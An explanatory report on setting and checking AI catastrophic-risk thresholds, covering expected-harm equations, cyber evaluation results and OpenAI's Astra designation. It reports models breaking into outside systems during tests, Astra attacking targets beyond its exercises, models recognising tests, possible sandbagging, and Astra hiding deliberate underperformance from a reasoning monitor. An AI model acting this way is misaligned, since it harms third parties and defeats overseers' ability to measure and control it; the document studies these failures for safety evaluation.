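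The lawmakers set how severe the harm must be and left the capability threshold to the companies. Under the New York act, a large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither state has specified how likely the harm must be, beyond the words "foreseeable and material". A one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar incident is presumably material, but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance would be.

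### The equations

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out the derivation for cyberattacks and biological attacks. They wanted a minimum threshold that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. Their measure is expected harm, the average harm per year once each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. For a single attack pathway, such as email fraud or ransomware against large companies, the equation is:

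E = N × P × h

Here E is the expected harm in a year, N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does. To find what AI adds, they take the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it, and add up the differences for all pathways:

ΔE = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

ΔE is the added harm, Σ is a sum over the pathways, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the world with AI and without it. A model can add harm by increasing the number of attempts, the chance that each one succeeds, or the damage each success causes.

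For an attack in several stages, P is the product of the chances at each one:

P = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(K)

K is the number of stages, and p(k) is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages completes stage k. If a stage has alternative routes, the attacker fails the stage only when every route fails. For example, if the attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting in through a fraudulent email and a 20 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw, and the two are independent, the overall chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent.

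The release condition then enters as a multiplier:

ΔE(r) = s(r) × ΔE

Here r is the release condition, and the multiplier s(r) is attackers' exposure to the model under that condition, relative to a public API, for which s is 1. Open weights can have a multiplier above 1 because anyone can copy the model and remove its refusals.

Suppose there are only two pathways, attacks on hospitals and email fraud. A hospital attack has three stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so 10 percent of attempts succeed. A new model raises the second chance to 0.6, which raises the overall success rate to 15 percent, and also draws in 20 more gangs. In email fraud, the model adds attempts but doesn't make them more convincing.

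| Pathway | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attacks, without AI | 100 | 0.10 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Hospital attacks, with AI | 120 | 0.15 | $10 million | $180 million |
| Email fraud, without AI | 100,000 | 0.10 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Email fraud, with AI | 120,000 | 0.10 | $10,000 | $120 million |

The model adds $80 million a year in expected harm from hospital attacks and $20 million from fraud, so ΔE is $100 million a year through a public API. With open weights and a multiplier of 2, it would be $200 million. If society will accept at most $10 million, the developer has to cut exposure to 10 percent of what a public API would give.

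### The cyber calibration

For the real calculation, Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion, an estimate of the yearly worldwide damage from cybercrime without AI. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti made this estimate by combining surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for spending on cyber defence, and they give a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

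They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from stealing passwords to sabotage on a national scale. For each, they assume how many additional attempts there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and how often those attempts would succeed. For password theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20 percent more with it, a success rate of 12 percent for the additional attempts and a loss of $10,000 each time:

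80,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten pathways together add $67.9 billion in expected harm a year. Anterola and colleagues take $1 billion, the figure in the two state laws, as the acceptable limit. Staying within that limit means cutting exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what a public API would give.

The results for each release condition, in billions of dollars of added harm a year, depend on which baseline one believes.

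| Release condition | Exposure relative to public API | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 1 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| API with safety filters | about 0.58 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted access | about 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | close to 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

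The single figure for vetted access is an average over very different attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume a multiplier of 0.001 for the least skilled criminals and 0.09 for states, because a petty fraudster will rarely pass an identity check, while an intelligence service can pose as a legitimate customer. They build each multiplier from five quantities: the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can still use, how many requests they can make, how often they escape detection, and how much leaks by other means, such as theft of the weights. They multiply the first four and add the fifth. If the first four were 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and leakage were 0.01, the multiplier would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, slightly too high for the $1 billion limit.

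### How far the cyber figures hold

The authors acknowledge that nearly all these inputs are their own judgements, apart from the baseline and one result from a practice network. They chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the multipliers. The verdict on vetted access is therefore fragile. If real exposure were a little over three times what they assume, vetted access would also exceed $1 billion at the central baseline. Checking this would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks and how often misuse escapes monitoring, some of which may not be public.

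Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, so Anterola and colleagues use a success rate of 0.60 for attacks on large companies. But when they multiply separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 0.084, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using 0.084 lowers the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because most of the added harm comes from cruder crimes.

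The calculation also omits some effects that would raise the estimate and others that would lower it. It counts only the additional attempts and leaves out any help the model gives to criminals who would have tried anyway, although the general equation could include it. If existing attackers on the six most common pathways reached the same success rates as the new ones, the added harm on those pathways would be about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does nothing for defenders. They test this by supposing that better defences cancel all the added harm from the four most common pathways, such as phishing and simple malware, which leaves $18.25 billion. At the lowest baseline, about $3.7 billion would remain.

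The harm from public access thus exceeds $1 billion a year in all these variations, and Anterola and colleagues confine their strong claims to this result. It is a weak result because a model stays under the $1 billion limit only if it increases the world's cybercrime by less than 0.2 percent at the $500 billion baseline, or 1 percent at the lowest baseline. A good translation tool that helped fraudsters write convincing emails might fail that test.

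The comparison with the state laws is the weakest part of the argument. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, whereas the laws concern a single incident. If each password theft causes a $10,000 loss, a billion dollars in losses represents 100,000 separate crimes, none of them close to catastrophic in the legal sense. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and ask readers to treat $1 billion as an order of magnitude, not as a claim about what the laws prohibit.

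Their inputs give only two of the ten pathways an average harm above $1 billion per successful attack: disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale sabotage. A public release would add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year on those two pathways, or one every 380 years. It would also add about one attack every three years through a widely used software supplier, which costs $500 million on average. Some of these attacks might exceed $1 billion, but we can't tell how many from the average. So under the same assumptions, public release is 68 times over the limit on yearly harm, but it is unclear whether it poses a catastrophic risk as the two states define it.

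The calibration also fails to produce a capability threshold, which was the purpose of starting from harm. Even for a model with the lowest possible score, one that never completes the practice attack, the calculation gives $49.9 billion a year in added harm. That is far above the $1 billion limit, so no score on the test corresponds to the limit. Anterola and colleagues do propose a trigger, any reliable sign that a model can complete the whole practice attack, but they justify it as a clear change in what models can do and note that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

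The remainder mostly concerns release. The equations show which facts about access a developer would have to measure before claiming that its controls are good enough. The near-zero figure for internal use is still an assumption. It accounts for rogue employees and thieves, but not for a model that attacks outsiders while being tested, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face.

### Why biology has no number

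Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but stopped before reaching a figure. For cyberattacks, records of real breaches provide some check on estimates of how many attacks are attempted, how often they succeed and how much they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

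The problem is worse because an attack has several stages. Anterola and colleagues list six: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Language models help most with the stages that depend on information, and tests concentrate on the same stages, but the main barriers are physical work and skills that people learn by practice.

A simplified attack might have three stages, with success chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the whole attack succeeds once in 200 attempts. A model that helps with the first stage can at most double this rate, to once in 100, by making that stage certain to succeed. A model that raises one of the other chances from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the attack five times as likely to succeed. Deriving a threshold therefore requires knowing how much a model helps at the difficult stages, which nobody has measured well.

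In 2024, Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared attack plans written with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in viability. However, the researchers scored whole plans rather than the separate stages, and the models they tested are now old.

Anthropic's trials cover more of the chain. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Outsiders can't repeat the trials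 to check either explanation.

Anterola and colleagues identify two missing pieces. The first is a test of the whole chain that independent groups have validated and that the best models have not already mastered. The second is expert estimates, with uncertainty ranges, of how much a model helps at each stage. The gap is widest for delivery, which none of the indicators they reviewed measures specifically.

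They do describe the threshold they would set with this evidence. They would combine the experts' estimates in a simulation and take the 90th percentile of the results. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the chance of success at that percentile by, for example, more than a factor of two, and if the increase came from acquiring, preparing or delivering the agent. Without that last condition, a model could cross the threshold by making planning easier, as in the example of the attack that still fails 99 times in 100.

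People disagree about how reassuring the difficult stages are. If there are three independent ways to acquire a material, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent, so a calculation that includes only one route understates the danger. Anterola and colleagues also expect automated laboratories and biological design tools to weaken the physical barriers, so any estimates would soon need revision.

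Even a completed threshold of this kind would not match the state laws. Anterola and colleagues aim it at mass-casualty attacks because companies write their own thresholds at that scale. A weapon that killed 60 people would fall far below that scale, but California and New York would count it as catastrophic.

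## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A threshold's wording is rarely precise enough to determine whether a particular model has crossed it. No test can measure whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, for example. The company that wrote the threshold therefore picks an indicator, a measurable result that stands in for that ability, and decides which result will count as crossing.

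OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra, describes the tests OpenAI used as indicators of the model's capability in biology. One is a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 56 percent. By OpenAI's count, Astra beat the marks on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. None of the four tests measures how much the model helps a novice, which is what the High threshold describes. OpenAI assumes that novices mostly lack practical laboratory skill and tests whether the model has the knowledge that goes with it. It acknowledges that trials with people in a laboratory may change its conclusion.

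### Choosing an indicator

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues judge candidate indicators by three criteria taken from earlier work on risk modelling. An indicator should be unsaturated, meaning that the best models do not already score near the maximum. Independent groups should have repeated it, and it should be directly relevant to the harm.

Most candidate benchmarks fail at least one of these criteria. The best models solve about 93 percent of Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, so a much more dangerous model could hardly score higher. BountyBench leaves plenty of room for higher scores, since models solve at most 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt, but it covers only one phase of an attack. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks built on real software flaws, and the top success rate on the full set is about 20 percent. OpenAI reported 81.8 percent for its model GPT-5.5, but on a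 subset of the tasks and with its own testing software. Comparing the two figures without accounting for these differences would wrongly suggest that models had become four times as good.

Anterola and colleagues prefer a simulated corporate network on which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured successive models. An attack on it takes 32 steps and ends with control of the network. Every model starts from the same foothold inside the network, which makes the results comparable but means the test doesn't measure whether a model can break in. The test is close to the harm because a model has to carry out the rest of the attack, including moving between machines and taking the data out, the stages where models tend to get stuck. It does not fully meet the second criterion because no independent group has yet repeated it.

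Even a good test of this kind covers only part of hacking ability. A model may be better at turning known flaws into working attacks than at finding new flaws, and Anterola and colleagues recommend tracking the two skills separately. They cite an analysis in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into attacks, while its advantage at finding new flaws was less clear.

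### The 32-step attack

The results that Anterola and colleagues collected show how quickly models improved on the simulated network.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
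| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The published figures differ. Some accounts give GPT-5.5 three completions instead of two; Anterola and colleagues take their figure from OpenAI's system card. The Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed three runs in ten, and later reported six. The average of 22 steps probably comes from the earlier test. If six runs had completed all 32 steps, the other four would have averaged only 7. With three complete runs, the other seven would have averaged about 18, which is more plausible for a model this capable.

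GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), while the other models had 100 million. This difference matters because models complete more steps on the network when they have more tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the average number of steps by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps, and the testers found no budget at which the gains stopped.

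One reason is probably that a longer run lets a model recover from its mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of getting past a difficult step each time it tries, and the tries are independent. With enough tokens for ten tries, the same model gets past the step 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A result of zero successes in ten runs at 100 million tokens therefore applies only to runs of that length, and an attacker could use more tokens.

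Anterola and colleagues propose that testers fix the budget, the testing software and the number of trials before they begin. Otherwise a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could stop testing early, and a critic who wanted to show that a model had crossed it could keep paying for tokens until it did. Fixed conditions make models comparable with one another but don't ensure that the tests resemble a real attack. Someone still has to decide how much money and patience an attacker might have.

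### Bringing out a model's full ability

The token budget is one part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. They also write better prompts, supply tools and sometimes train the model further on the task. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because more elicitation might have produced a higher score.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question gets no marks even if it knows the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, with 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63 percent, below the pass mark of 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90. Without this adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four tests for High instead of three.

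The adjustment gives an upper limit, because the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran its own biological tests on Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. Doing the same with OpenAI's 60 questions would give roughly 38 right answers out of 44, or 86 percent. For the harder tests that bear on its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. This method is better, but the testers then have to show that the altered model is otherwise as capable as the one customers will use.

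A score can also overstate a model's ability. One of OpenAI's cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component and asks it to turn each into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting. But on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of these old flaws in training, so the perfect score may partly reflect memory. In another test, early versions of Astra used the name of a setting that the testers had left visible to work out how many answers were correct.

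### What two successes in ten establish

GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten trials, which suggests a success rate of 20 percent. With so few trials, this estimate is uncertain, and Anterola and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent. They use the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the interval from the probabilities of each possible number of successes.

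Let p be the model's true success rate. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which a model would succeed two or more times in ten only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no success and of exactly one. The equation gives p ≈ 0.025. The upper end is the value at which a model would succeed two or fewer times only 2.5 percent of the time:

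(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.556. A result of two completions in ten attempts therefore can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in forty attempts from one that succeeds more than half the time.

If the true count was three, the interval is similar, at 0.07 to 0.65. For six completions it is 0.26 to 0.88. Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview substantially exceeds GPT-5.5 on this test. That may well be true, but two equally capable models with a total of eight completions in twenty attempts would differ by at least this much about 17 percent of the time. The Institute's two results for Mythos Preview could also easily differ by chance.

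### A rule that one success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues propose starting stronger safeguards when the lower end of this interval is above zero, at a budget of 100 million tokens and with the number of trials fixed in advance. They use the interval so that the decision will not depend on one lucky run.

The rule doesn't achieve this. With one success in n trials, the lower end is the value of p that solves 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so

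p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With one success in ten trials, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 0.0025, and with one in a thousand it is about 0.000025. It gets smaller as the number of trials grows but never reaches zero. With no successes, the lower end is zero by definition. The rule is therefore the same as "start safeguards after the first success", and the confidence interval adds nothing.

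The number of trials does affect the outcome. If a model succeeds on each independent trial with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the same model can be very unlikely or almost certain to trigger the safeguards, depending on n.

| True success rate | 10 trials | 50 trials | 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 87 percent |
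| 5 percent | 40 percent | 92 percent | over 99 percent |
| 20 percent | 89 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |

A developer that can choose its own number of trials has a reason to choose a small one. Fixing the number in advance prevents the developer from stopping when the results suit it, but whoever sets the number is also deciding how rare a success must be to be tolerable.

There is still a good case for acting on one success. A model can't complete 32 steps of an attack by luck, as it might guess a quiz answer, so one genuine completion shows that it has the ability, though not how reliably it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues also argue that a line between no successes and some is harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5 percent. They could drop the interval and check that the completion was real, for instance that the model didn't exploit a fault in the testing software.

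A stricter version could require the lower end of the range to exceed 5 percent. Three completions in ten would meet that requirement but two would not, so whether the safeguards applied to GPT-5.5 would depend on how the discrepancy over its results was resolved. A more cautious version could use the upper end instead, and start safeguards unless the developer had shown that the rate was low. Showing that would require many more than ten trials.

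Anterola and colleagues also defend the line by arguing that the first models to complete the attack, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, did so at the points where OpenAI and the Institute had each identified a meaningful threshold. This is doubtful for OpenAI, which had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, although that model completed the attack in none of ten attempts. A rule meant to be a minimum for all companies would therefore have taken effect later than OpenAI's own.

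### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework lists safeguards to put in place before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. They guard against misalignment, in which a model deceives its users or works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and critics claimed in February that it had not put these safeguards in place.

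OpenAI disputed that its framework required the safeguards in this case, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that the safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this autonomy.

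The reply is fairly reasonable as a view of the danger, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour can do little harm on its own initiative. But it makes the safeguards depend on a second capability, which also needs an indicator and a pass mark. The burden of proof matters too, because a model that "has not demonstrated" an ability may still have it if nobody has tested it hard enough.

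The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI partly answered in August, writing that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

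Johnson and others also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" they had. Johnson acknowledged that the wording leaves room for dispute. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the July breach were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the level but promised a technical report. It later confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High, and it named no model as Critical before Astra.

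A real attack is better evidence than any simulation in one respect, because its target is real. But it happens only once, under uncontrolled conditions, and may involve only some of the abilities listed in the threshold.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It cited expert assessments and strong preliminary results from internal evaluations over the previous few days, but gave no scores.

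OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the capability, which reversed the burden of proof from the GPT-5.3-Codex case. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and planned tests with government agencies. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would also slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

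As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused. OpenAI also expected staff to stop any activity that triggered a serious alert from its monitors if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Separately, after the July breach, OpenAI had begun a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, including part of Astra's training.

OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September and gave three kinds of evidence. The first was the perfect score on ExploitBench, which it discounted because of possible contamination. The second was a replacement test that OpenAI built from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded much more often on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. The third was expert-led work in which Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser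 and a well-defended operating system and combined them into working attacks.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the threshold's wording, which covers flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems. The announcement describes only a few. It also doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have called Astra Critical, unlike OpenAI's biology tests. Experts looked at the results together and made a judgement. The fixed procedure that Anterola and colleagues want would be easier for outsiders to check, but it might be too rigid at this level, because it is hard to write a test for an ability that no model has had before.

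The two announcements were 25 days apart, so Astra received the designation only after OpenAI had prepared the safeguards, and four days after it had restarted its largest training run. The provisional finding had caused a partial pause, but according to the published account, the final one caused no new halt. Understanding what a threshold does in practice therefore requires looking at the response to "cannot rule out" as much as the response to "Critical".

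OpenAI gives a committee of its board oversight of management's decisions about safeguards, so no outside body had to agree to the release.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including automatic filters on requests and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, are meant to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI first let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend this access to defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned ordinary users that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

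OpenAI then released a much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reports that it became available in October to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. OpenAI rated the model Critical and kept the protections it had built for Astra. The new Terra costs half as much to use as the previous one, which was released in July and which OpenAI rated High in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

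A test with a fixed number of tokens doesn't show whether one model is cheaper to misuse than another. Price matters because it limits how many tokens an attacker can afford. Terra costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes, so an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost at most $500. OpenAI claims that Terra performs on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. If that held for cyberattacks, an attacker could afford ten times as many tokens for the same money, an increase that improved results on the simulated network by up to 59 percent. It may not hold, because Terra left half the tasks unsolved on a difficult coding benchmark, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI still recommends Astra for the most complex coding.

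The Critical rating does not determine who can use a model. In November OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it had built to find and exploit flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, and that only a small group of vetted customers can use it. Terra has the same rating but is open to anyone with an eligible paid subscription. The difference is in the safeguards and how much of each model's ability they let people use.

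### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as it would elsewhere, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. Astra's written reasoning treated the task as a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

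Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found higher rates in its own, more artificial scenarios. Astra's rate was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo concluded, partly because it had only three days, that this was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

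A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute encountered the second problem when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled out such access more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the result is much less worrying. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so the Institute is running further experiments.

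One partial remedy is to compare only the cases in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested. When OpenAI did this with its coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53 percent difference across all cases. The similar result is reassuring, but this method detects only suspicion that a model writes down. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, so it may have suspected a test in some of the remaining cases without writing so.

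If a model recognises that it is being tested, this weakens evidence that it has a capability much less than evidence that it lacks one. A model can't fake a working attack on a well-defended browser, so the Critical designation stands whether or not Astra knew it was being tested. But recognising the test would weaken the evidence for the safeguards OpenAI needed to release the model.

A model could hide a capability by deliberately underperforming. To test whether it would notice this, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI then told Astra to avoid detection too. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show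 that it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that if the model tried, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra scored below the mark on all four current tests for Critical capability in biology, and OpenAI relied on those scores when it kept the model at High.

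## No-observed-effect levels and what a clean test result supports

Many safety decisions depend on results like Astra's in biology, in which testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it. Toxicologists use similar results to set limits on chemicals, starting with the highest dose at which they observed no harm. No AI developer's framework appears to use this method by name, so the comparison is an analogy. The analogy is useful because toxicologists have argued for about forty years over how much a clean result proves.

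### From tested doses to an exposure limit

To find out how much of a food additive people can safely eat, toxicologists might give several groups of animals different daily doses and give a control group none. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), guidance for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains how assessors use the results. For each harmful effect, such as liver damage, they compare every dosed group with the control group and find the highest dose at which they detect no effect. The lowest of these doses across all the harmful effects is the study's no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The lowest tested dose at which they detect harm is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL).

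Regulators divide the NOAEL by a safety factor, usually 100, to allow for differences between laboratory animals and people (a factor of ten) and among people (another factor of ten). EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation of aspartame (E 951)* (2013) gives a NOAEL for the sweetener of 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. That is 2.8 grams a day for a 70-kilogram person. If even the lowest dose tested causes harm, assessors may start from the LOAEL instead, often with an extra safety factor because a smaller dose might still be harmful.

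The division is simple, but choosing the starting dose takes judgement. *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame*, a critique in *Archives of Public Health*, counts 16 studies that imply a NOAEL below 4,000 milligrams, so the limit depends on which studies the assessors trust. Assessors can also disagree about whether a small change in the animals is harmful. Hardy and colleagues mention that EFSA and an expert committee of two United Nations agencies reached different decisions on the veterinary drug ractopamine.

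### How the size of a study changes the limit

In a hypothetical example, toxicologists test a chemical on groups of ten animals and then repeat the study with groups of fifty. At each dose, the same share of animals falls ill in both studies.

| Daily dose (mg per kg) | Ill, of 10 | Ill, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 200 | 5 | 25 |

In the smaller study, five animals fell ill at 200 milligrams and none in the control group. If the chemical did nothing, all five cases would land in the dosed group about 1.6 percent of the time. This is below the usual 5 percent cut-off, so the toxicologists count it as an effect. At 100 milligrams there were two cases, and chance would put both in the dosed group about 24 percent of the time, which is above the cut-off. The LOAEL is therefore 200 and the NOAEL is 100, even though a fifth of the animals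 were ill at that dose. Dividing the NOAEL by 100 gives a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram per day.

In the larger study, the five cases at 50 milligrams count as an effect because chance would produce that result only 2.8 percent of the time. The NOAEL therefore falls to 25 and the limit to 0.25. The smaller study's limit is four times as high for the same chemical. Haber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* that this discourages companies from running larger and better studies.

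The benchmark dose avoids this problem. Toxicologists choose a small increase in response, fit a curve to all the data, and find the dose at which the curve reaches that increase. For effects that an animal either has or doesn't have, EFSA and the American Environmental Protection Agency both generally work with an increase of 10 percent in extra risk:

extra risk = [p(d) − p(0)] / [1 − p(0)]

Here p(d) is the probability of illness at dose d, and p(0) is the probability without the chemical. Extra risk is the share of otherwise healthy animals that the chemical makes ill.

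The one-hit model, in which any exposure carries some risk, gives a simple curve for this example:

p(d) = 1 − e^(−bd)

The best fit to either study is b = 0.0026, and the extra risk reaches 10 percent at about 40 milligrams. This figure is uncertain, so toxicologists use the lower end of its confidence interval, called the BMDL. At 95 percent confidence, the BMDL is about 24 milligrams in the smaller study and 32 in the larger one. The larger study now gives the higher limit because its estimate of the curve is more precise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the BMDL in place of the NOAEL and then applies uncertainty factors (also called safety factors).

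### Why some toxicologists keep the NOAEL

*Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), by the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government, reviews the standard objections to the NOAEL. The NOAEL has to be one of the doses in the study, even if the data suggest a safe level between two of them. It effectively uses the results from only the control group and one other group. It also doesn't measure how large an effect the study could have missed. Haber and colleagues report that, in various studies, the upper bound on extra risk at the NOAEL was typically close to 10 percent. A finding of "no observed effect" can therefore be consistent with a dose that makes up to about one animal in ten ill.

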